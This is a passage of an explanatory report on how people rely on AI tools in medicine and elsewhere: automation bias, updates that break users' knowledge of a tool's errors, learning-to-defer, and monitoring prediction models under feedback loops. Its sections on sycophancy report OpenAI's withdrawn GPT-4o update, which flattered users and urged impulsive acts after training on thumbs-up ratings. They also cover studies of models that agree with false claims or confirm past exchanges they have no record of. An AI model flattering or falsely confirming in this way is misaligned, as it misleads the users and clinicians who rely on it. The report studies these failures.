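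Parasuraman and colleagues come closest to observing adaptation. Their participants monitored the automation less well as they gained experience of its constant reliability, although that experience lasted only 20 minutes. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment also had time to build trust, since the first ten suggestions were all correct. But no comparison group started with incorrect suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much those ten mattered.

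The studies of missed cancers, biased predictions and flawed chatbot advice measure how far people rely on a tool at first, but not how that reliance changes with use. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the screening readers had little previous experience with AI. After a year with the same product, they might trust it more and catch even fewer of its misses, or they might learn its weaknesses and catch more. The radiologist Paola Clauser fears the first outcome, warning in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

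The learning experiments come closer to measuring deskilling and never-skilling because they tested people after taking the tool away. Shen and Tamkin showed that programmers learned less about a new library in one session. They did not show that the programmers would still know less after using it for six months. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use and say that the effect might have disappeared within hours. It could equally build up with daily use.

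According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not at the scale of current AI use, while usage data cover enough people but do not record what they learn. The colonoscopy studies cover periods longer than a single session but shorter than a career, but they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI.

A hospital group could run an experiment by introducing a tool at randomly chosen clinics and adding old scans with known answers to the normal workload, including some that the tool gets wrong. Comparing how many of those errors doctors caught in the first week and after six months would measure adaptation directly. The hospital group would have to make sure that no planted scan affected a real patient's care, and doctors who knew about the scheme might check more carefully than usual.

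### Judging before seeing the advice

The most directly tested remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers to see an AI recommendation either before or after they had made their own judgment. Those who judged first were less likely to follow misleading advice, perhaps because they had something to compare it with. But people can also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

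*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) shows both effects. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one version, they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

- When the AI was wrong, people's first answer was right in 74% of cases, and they kept 84% of those right answers after the AI disagreed. They therefore ended up right about 62% of the time, so the wrong advice still cost them 12 points.
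- When the AI was right, their first answer was wrong in only 11% of cases, but they stuck to 41% of those wrong answers. They ended up right about 96% of the time, up from 89%.

People followed the AI less in this version than when its advice appeared alongside the photographs, but their overall performance was not significantly different. In their first answers, people also did worse on the pairs that the AI got wrong. A user's independent judgement protects less against a tool's errors if the cases the tool gets wrong are also hard for the user.

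The order can also affect a language model's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* compared doctors who saw the AI's analysis first with doctors who used it as a second opinion. In the second group, the doctor's assessment seemed to influence the AI, even though the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first. Doctors who take the AI's agreement as confirmation could then become more confident in a mistake. The software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's assessment until the model has produced its own.

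Judging first also takes time. The breast radiologists at Urbanside already judged first and still dismissed most of the AI's marks. Making them record their judgement would help only if they then took time over disagreements. With more than 100 patients a day, even ten extra seconds per patient would add about 17 minutes a day.

Patients may welcome doctors making their own assessment before using AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reading about medical consultations were averse to doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor made an independent assessment first.

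Other remedies also have drawbacks. Varying a tool's reliability made people better at monitoring it in the 1993 experiment, but no hospital could justify making a diagnostic tool worse for part of the day. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the radiology society RSNA. That could help users judge a doubtful mark, but it would not help them find a cancer the tool had left unmarked. Taib and colleagues recommend setting tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers are better at dismissing false marks than at finding cancers the tool missed. But a lower threshold would also produce more marks, and AuntMinnie reports that median reading time was 34 seconds for mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none.

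An assistant could give learners hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues' results tentatively support this, but most of their participants used the assistant to get answers when they had the choice. If an employer introduced a hints-only assistant, staff might go back to one that did the work for them.

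## Studies of tools that change to fit their users

Most of the experiments on error detection used a tool that stayed the same. A tool that changes to fit its users lets them keep their skills and habits, but a new version can make their knowledge of its errors out of date, which is one argument for locking a model. A tool that fits one person closely may also repeat that person's mistakes.

Makers can change a tool for everyone, for a group or for one person. If every hospital gets the same version, as with Epic's first sepsis model, one hospital's tests are useful to the rest. Makers might tune a tool to a group by giving junior doctors a more sensitive setting than senior ones. Personalisation fits the tool to one user, as when a chatbot remembers a doctor's specialty and past conversations. Two doctors may then get different answers to the same question, so one doctor's experience is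 a poor guide to how well the tool works for the other.

### Updates that make users' knowledge out of date

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions about those patients than before.

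The researchers tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether boxes were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Someone who accepted every recommendation would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

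After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern, for example on small blue squares. If the new version made errors on other kinds of box, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version. They saw the result after every box, so they could relearn the pattern fairly quickly. A radiologist who has to wait years to learn about a missed cancer could take far longer to relearn a tool's errors.

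Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. To see how real models score, the researchers trained one version on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the second version was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Few updates to an established product involve 25 times as much data, so most would probably cause less disruption. A maker that compares only the overall accuracy of two versions would miss the new errors.

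A better tool can let more errors through. Suppose users of version 1 have learned that it often misreads blurred scans, and they catch 80% of its errors there. Version 2 makes fewer errors on blurred scans but misreads some sharp ones, which version 1 always got right. Users trust the tool on sharp scans, so they catch only 10% of those errors.

| Per 1,000 scans | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
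| Errors on blurred scans | 100 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by users | 80 | 24 |
| Errors on sharp scans | 0 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by users | 0 | 3 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 20 | 33 |

The tool's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but 65% more errors get past the users. The compatibility score is 870 ÷ 900, or about 97%, so a high score does not guarantee safety. Users would have to catch 16 of the 30 errors on sharp scans to let through no more errors than they did with version 1.

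The maker could instead release a version with 70 errors, all on blurred scans. It would be slightly less accurate than version 2, but only 14 errors would get through. Bansal and colleagues propose a way to train models in this direction. Ordinary training ignores what the previous version got right, so they add an extra penalty for errors on those cases:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

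A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In their tests, the researchers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain reduced accuracy more.

Users also differ in which cases they trust a tool to handle. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to each user. In one test this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 13% on average, with wide variation. The "users" were categories of people in a dataset, such as wives and husbands, so the test does not show how professionals would respond.

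### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Makers of chatbots can train them on users' ratings, but this may reward sycophancy, which means pleasing users when the model should correct them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how sycophancy got into an update of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

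OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

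OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will make the model flatter more, and ratings in the trial will then make the flattering version look like an improvement. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

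OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem across its users quickly, but ChatGPT had a great many users and the change was conspicuous. A hospital whose assistant became slightly more agreeable might see no sign of it in staff feedback.

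### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found that many models become more agreeable when given information about the user, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

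A memory profile summarising what a student's chats had revealed raised the share of sycophantic answers by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The students' full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, of 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. If so, makers could reduce sycophancy by changing that instruction.

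Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. They counted a response as "inappropriate agreement" when the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. The table shows the average change across 14 models, compared with giving each model the message alone.

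| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation, with no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long technical conversation, with no profile | −1.5 points |

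Every model became more agreeable when the user profile matched the message, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match. Personalisation therefore does not have to cause a large increase in agreement with mistakes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that user feedback may not always teach a model to flatter. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended heavily on who gave the ratings. For false claims about moral or personal matters, members of the public who voted on a model-ranking website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators in a project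 on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Automated ratings can cause the same problem. The researchers asked a language model to write marking criteria for values such as social harmony, and its criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When they trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, it agreed inappropriately about three points more often than when they trained it on the opposite criteria. They had picked these values because they expected this effect. With randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions.

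Neither study tested professionals at work, and a student's quarrel with a friend is quite different from a diagnosis, but some of the failures would matter in a hospital. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with long-term memory, includes "memory-level" sycophancy, in which a model confirms a past exchange that is not in its records. If a doctor wrote, "As we established last week, this patient has no allergies," an assistant that confirmed this without any record of it would make a guess look like a fact.

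### Why a tool that mirrors its user is a poor check

A second opinion is useful because the second person or tool can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A tool is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. The maker then personalises the tool, and it repeats the doctor's answer in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

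| Per 1,000 questions | Independent tool | Tool that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor's errors that the tool contradicts | 90 | 45 |
| Doctor's errors that the tool confirms | 10 | 55 |
| Doctor's right answers that the tool contradicts | 90 | 45 |

The tool's accuracy stays the same because the doctor it copies is also right 90% of the time. A hospital that measured only accuracy would see no change, even though the tool now confirms more than five times as many of the doctor's errors. The doctor would also get half as many mistaken objections and might well prefer the new version, so thumbs-up ratings would show an improvement.

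Agreement is also less informative with the copying tool. When the doctor and the independent tool agree, both are wrong in about 1.2% of cases (10 of 820), compared with 6% (55 of 910) for the copying tool. A doctor who treats agreement as confirmation will be too confident, and so will a hospital that reviews only the cases where the two disagree.

A personalised assistant can remember that a doctor likes short answers without letting the doctor's opinions affect its conclusions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems might leave out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction.

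### Tuning a tool to its users' weak points

A tool can also fit its users by being strong where they are weak. This would be an advance, because people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two would alone, according to an analysis of 106 experiments cited by Moghaddam and Alipour.

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Without AI, the volunteers recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones.

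The researchers simulated three AI assistants, each correct 75% of the time, and randomly gave each volunteer one of them. The first mistook flowing vessels for stalled ones as often as it mistook stalled vessels for flowing ones. The second rarely mistook a flowing vessel for a stalled one. The third complemented the volunteers by catching 95% of stalls. It also raised many false alarms, but people who are good at recognising flow can reject those.

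Across all the volunteers, the choice of assistant made no significant difference. But for those of middling ability, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the complementary assistant, which is better than either they or the assistant managed alone. With each of the other two assistants, their accuracy rose by about four points, which could be due to chance. Only eight people of middling ability had the complementary assistant, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The weakest volunteers improved with any assistant, and the strongest stayed at 88%.

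The result fits the advice from the British mammogram study to set tools to miss fewer cancers. But this kind of tuning depends on users keeping the same weaknesses. If the volunteers became good at spotting stalls, the complementary assistant would give them little except false alarms. If they came to rely on it and stopped rejecting its false alarms, they would repeat its errors. Inkpen and colleagues tested each volunteer in a single sitting, so they could not tell whether the benefit lasted.

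The volunteers also knew little about their assistant's errors. Of the 16 people with the complementary assistant who answered a question about its errors, only five knew that it made more of them on flowing vessels. Ten thought it made errors equally often on both kinds of vessel. Some evidently benefited without understanding the tool, but people who can't describe its errors would probably struggle to notice if an update changed those errors.

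### Handing cases to people

In "learning to defer", a system learns both to answer questions and to decide which ones to leave to a person. It hands over a case when

P(the person is right about this case) ≥ P(the system's best answer is right)

If the system is 80% sure about an X-ray and the radiologist gets 90% of similar X-rays right, the radiologist should decide. The 90% figure comes from the radiologist's past answers, so this rule can become outdated when the radiologist's accuracy changes.

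*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared systems that assume a person's accuracy is fixed with systems that track changes in it. People's accuracy can change a good deal even within a day. In a study the paper cites, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

In one experiment, the systems sorted photographs with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The systems that tracked these changes were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the fixed ones, and also more accurate than the simulated people or the image classifier alone. The improvement was similar when the researchers used the annotators' real answers, though they had only 200 from each. Another experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired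 over the working week. Tracking raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.837, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

These results suggest that deferral can still work as its users change if the system continues to measure them. But Mou and colleagues mostly studied fatigue, which follows a pattern that a system can learn in advance. In the photograph experiment, the system kept nearly all of its advantage without feedback on whether the person had been right, because it had already learned when performance declines. Deskilling doesn't follow such a predictable pattern, so a system would have to detect it from feedback. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies larger changes, including experts who drift between perfect accuracy and guessing, but these are also simulated.

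Suppose a system gets 85% of a certain kind of X-ray right and hands them all to a doctor who gets 90% right. Over several years, the doctor comes to rely on AI for other work, and their unaided accuracy falls to 80%. If nobody updates the rule for which X-rays go to the doctor, the system will keep handing these over, and the hospital's accuracy on them will be five percentage points lower than if the system had read them itself.

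A system that does track the doctor might stop handing over these X-rays. It would then not detect whether the doctor got better at reading them, because it can measure the doctor's accuracy only on cases that it hands over and that somebody later checks. The doctor would also get less practice. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over cases just to gather feedback, which could also help the doctor keep the skill.

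People may also behave differently simply because a system has deferred to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in a wildlife conservation task, that people's accuracy on the cases deferred to them depended on what the researchers told them about the AI's prediction and its decision to defer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding the AI's less reliable predictions from clinicians prevented some of the harm that wrong ones would have done. However, clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction missed more cases that needed attention, perhaps because they took this as reassurance. Designers who estimate the benefits of deferral from people's unaided accuracy could therefore be too optimistic.

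### Helping users keep up with a new version

Users can adjust to a revision only if they know about it. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. It later promised to tell users about subtle updates as well as major ones, and to describe the known limitations of each.

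The content of a notice can affect how well users catch errors. In the example of the blurred scans, a true message that accuracy had risen from 90% to 94% could make users less careful. A message that the new version misreads some sharp scans would show them where to look. If it led them to catch 18 of the 30 new errors instead of three, 18 errors in total would get through, slightly fewer than with version 1. To write such a message, the maker has to run both versions on the same cases and look for a pattern in those that only the old version got right. The compatibility score requires the same comparison, so this would take little extra work.

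Companies that build professional tools on language models can sometimes choose when to switch versions by specifying a dated one, such as the 14 April 2025 version of GPT 4.1 Mini that Jain and colleagues used. Companies can then test the next version on their own cases before their staff see it, whereas people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT received that model's April update automatically.

In a staged release, a maker gives a new version to a few users first, which limits the harm if something is wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but the trial could not reveal a fault that users liked. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the trial results look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them directly. A hospital could test for sycophancy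 more directly by giving the new version cases in which a doctor has already recorded a wrong diagnosis and counting how often it disagrees.

Rollback, or restoring the previous version, is the last resort. Moghaddam and Alipour found that research on adaptive tools seldom specifies how to check, activate or revoke an update. OpenAI was able to restore the old GPT-4o in about a day. It did so only a few days after releasing the update, so users had little to unlearn. After a year, rollback would be harder on users, because they would have learned where the new version goes wrong and perhaps forgotten where the old one did. They would need warnings about the old version's errors, just as they would for any update.

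## Statistical models of how users' reliance hides a tool's errors

A hospital can roll back a bad version of a tool only if somebody notices that it is bad. Noticing most changes in an error rate requires comparing the tool's past predictions with what later happened to the patients. A model is well calibrated if its percentages match real frequencies, so that 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk fall ill. If a year later only 20% of patients given that risk fall ill, the model may have decayed.

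Predictions are simple to compare with outcomes when nobody acts on them. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a weather forecast, which has no effect on the rain. But hospitals buy prediction models so that staff will act on them. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The records then show a warning but no low blood pressure, just as they would after a false alarm. Because of this feedback loop, a model looks less accurate the more doctors heed it and the better the treatment works.

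### How a change in trust can cancel out a change in accuracy

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 30% of whom would fall ill without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. Doctors trust the model and treat 90% of the flagged patients. Later the model becomes less accurate, and only 20% of the patients it flags would fall ill without treatment. By then doctors have lost confidence in it and treat only 35% of those patients.

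| Per 1,000 flagged patients | Sound model, trusted | Decayed model, less trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 30% | 20% |
| Treated patients | 900 | 350 |
| Treated patients who fall ill | 135 | 35 |
| Untreated patients who fall ill | 30 | 130 |
| All who fall ill | 165 (16.5%) | 165 (16.5%) |

A hospital that tracked only the share of flagged patients who fall ill would see no change. That share is

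risk without treatment × (1 − share treated × reduction in risk from treatment)

In the example, the risk falls, but the part in brackets rises just enough to offset this. If doctors had kept treating 90% of flagged patients, the share falling ill would have dropped to 11%, and the hospital might have noticed. The share can also change when nothing is wrong with the model. If doctors treat 35% of flagged patients at first and 90% later, as their trust grows, the share falling ill drops from about 25% to 16.5%.

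An obvious remedy is to look only at the untreated patients, whose outcomes no treatment has altered. Their rate of illness does fall from 30% to 20% in the example. But trust also determines how many of them there are. If doctors still treat 90% of flagged patients, the hospital has 100 untreated patients to judge by, and the standard error of their rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

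A 10-point decay is then about 2.2 standard errors. Even with a perfectly sound model, a hospital that checked every month could expect chance alone to produce a gap that large about once every three years, or once in 36 checks. If doctors treat only 35%, 650 patients go untreated, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the same decay is about 5.6 standard errors. The more doctors rely on the model, therefore, the harder it is for monitoring to detect decay.

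These calculations assume that doctors choose at random which flagged patients to treat. More plausibly, they treat the sicker ones first. Suppose half of the flagged patients have a 45% risk and half have a 15% risk, which still averages 30%. If doctors treat all of the sicker half and most of the others, the 100 untreated patients all have a 15% risk, and the model appears to predict twice the true risk.

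Now suppose the model decays, so the two risks become 30% and 10%, and doctors treat 350 of the sicker patients. Of the 650 untreated patients, 95 fall ill, or 14.6%. The rate among untreated patients is almost unchanged from 15%, although the true risk has fallen by a third.

### A method for monitoring untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a procedure that can work even when doctors do not choose at random which patients to treat. It compares each untreated patient's outcome with that patient's predicted risk, so it does not matter that untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks. The procedure keeps a cumulative sum, much like the running score that the Japanese team used for endoscopists, but with each patient's predicted risk in place of a fixed target. The sum drifts away from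 zero once the predictions are wrong. Since a model could decay at any time, the procedure looks for the largest drift over any stretch of patients ending with the latest one.

The procedure raises an alarm when the drift passes a limit. The software sets this limit by simulating many series of outcomes in which the model is still right, then choosing a value that only a set share of them, such as 10%, would ever cross. It recalculates the limit as new patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients changes with doctors' habits. As evidence that such changes are realistic, Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS, a sepsis alert, which found that how likely clinicians were to interact with the alert depended on their previous experience of it.

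The method requires one of two assumptions. The first is that doctors' choices depend only on the predicted risk, other factors in the records, and things that have no bearing on the outcome. Untreated patients are then typical of all patients with the same records. The second assumption allows doctors to use information missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looks, but requires the resulting bias to stay the same size over time, so that it cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another. In the example with sicker and healthier patients, the untreated group's rate was 15 points too low before the decay and about five points too low afterwards, so neither assumption would hold if the records did not show who was sicker.

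Feng and colleagues simulated three kinds of doctor to find out how trust affects detection. Some ignored the model's predictions. Others had calibrated trust, so they treated, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40%. Over-trusting doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. The researchers then changed patients' true risks and recorded how long the alarm took to go off.

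When the risks of low-risk and high-risk patients changed equally, over-trust had little effect on detection time and may even have shortened it. When the change was largest among high-risk patients, over-trust delayed the alarm substantially, because over-trusting doctors had treated almost all of those patients and left few untreated ones for the procedure to use. A hospital that expects a model to go wrong on its highest-risk patients may therefore need more than passive monitoring. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding the recommendation from some patients' doctors, where that is ethical.

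The researchers also deliberately broke the second assumption by having doctors change how much weight they gave to unrecorded information. In the worst case, doctors made this change at the same moment as the decay, and the procedure's power to detect the decay fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this case unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model went wrong, but a gradual version seems quite plausible. Doctors who notice a few bad predictions and start to rely more on their own observations are good at catching individual errors, but this change can make the decay harder to see in the hospital's data. Allegheny's call screeners had a similar effect when they compensated for wrong scores without discovering the fault behind them.

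In a test on real records, the method took several months to detect a change, even with a tolerance for false alarms of 20%. The researchers trained a model on surgical patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, then simulated monitoring it from December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May of that year. Possible causes included a new policy on anti-sickness drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic. When the researchers instead retrained the model after every 10 patients, the method found no change in its calibration. They used separate patients for retraining and monitoring, because a model can look better than it is on patients whose outcomes helped train it.

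### Choosing which kind of error to look for

A hospital also has to decide what counts as decay in a model's performance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six monitoring strategies for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. When the model predicts a high risk, doctors can book a follow-up appointment within five days, which may prevent the return.

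The strategies combined three standards with two sources of data. The loosest standard requires the model's positive and negative predictions to be right often enough on average. A stricter one requires this in each of several groups of patients. The strictest requires that the model's predicted risks are not overconfident in any group, which rules out predicting a risk of 80% when the true risk is 60%. The hospital could get data by observing what doctors chose to do or by assigning follow-up appointments partly at random.

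In the simulations, a naive monitor that ignored doctors' responses was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, but among the slowest in other settings. Its speed in the first case was partly due to doctors' responses rather than the change, because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped as soon as doctors began to act on it. Of the strategies that accounted for doctors' responses, those that checked for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect a change.

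Assigning follow-up appointments at random sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with an appointment, which doctors booked less often than not, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without one. Feng and colleagues judged it reasonable to use ordinary, non-randomised data to check this model for overconfidence. This assumes that the records contain every relevant influence on doctors' decisions. It also requires the model to have been well calibrated from the start, because an alarm could otherwise reflect an old fault in a small group of patients rather than a new one.

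### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

In the sepsis example, a good model looks bad because doctors prevent what it predicts. A bad model can also look good if doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these were the patients who benefited from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

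As an invented example, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive but only 20 of the second. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. Twenty more patients die within six months, but a centre that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

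A falling AUC can also mean that a model is helping patients. If nobody was treated before, and doctors use the model to give effective treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes move closer to those of low-risk patients, and the model's predictions distinguish the two groups less well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain disappointing results such as those for Epic's first sepsis model. A hospital that withdrew a model because its AUC had fallen might therefore lose a tool that benefited its patients.

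Checking calibration at the cancer centre would show that something had changed, since the model would predict 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived, but not whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it has not changed their treatment decisions or the changes have not affected outcomes. So a hospital should not expect a useful model to stay calibrated across all its patients.

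These proofs apply to a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real models use many facts, and real doctors do not follow a cutoff mechanically. The proofs still show that AUC and calibration cannot establish whether a model is safe, but they provide little evidence of how often hospitals have harmed patients this way.

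### Retraining on records that a model has shaped

Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can carry the distortion into the next version. In the first example, flagged patients now fall ill 16.5% of the time, so a retrained model would estimate similar patients' risk at about 16.5% instead of 30%. A hospital that flags patients above 20% would stop flagging them. Doctors would then treat fewer of them, more would fall ill, and the next retrained model might flag them again.

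Retraining can also settle on a misleading risk score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat patients with higher scores more intensively, repeated retraining could settle on a score of 30%. Doctors would respond with a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at exactly 30%. The model would then look perfectly calibrated, but the patient would get less treatment than a risk of 50% calls for.

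When doctors withhold treatment because of a prediction, retraining can make the prediction more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients no longer get ECMO, so they die, and the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO might improve in the meantime, but the hospital would have no records showing that these patients could now survive with it.

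Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, estimated the size of such effects by simulating the use of models on records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the outcome it predicted, and measured specificity, the share of other patients it did not flag.

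| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a model that predicts death, after using it | Model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital builds a model to predict death after using one for kidney injury | New model loses 8% to 15% |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

After one round of retraining, the model raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. In all three scenarios, models trained on the altered records did worse than the original, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023). The second scenario is a particular problem for hospitals, because a team building a new model may not know that an older one has affected the records the team is using. Vaid and colleagues note that hospitals rarely know in advance how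 often doctors will follow a model or how much this will help, so the wide ranges are not forecasts for any particular hospital.

Retraining works much better when predictions have not influenced the outcomes, and is then a reasonable response to a changing population of patients. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used eight years of records from an Australian emergency department to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Staff never saw the predictions. Retraining every three or six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to about 0.89 and cut the error in the predicted number of beds needed each day from 7.4 to between 4 and 4.5. Without retraining, the average AUC over the six test years was no lower than in the original data, but the predicted percentages became less accurate.

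### Why the same override rate can mean opposite things

Users override a tool less when it makes fewer mistakes, but also when they stop looking for its mistakes. Override rates are therefore an ambiguous warning signal, although hospitals can collect them without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and users catch 80% of the wrong ones they check and never override a right one.

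| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share that users check | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | All | 80 | 20 |
| The tool improves | 50 | All | 40 | 10 |
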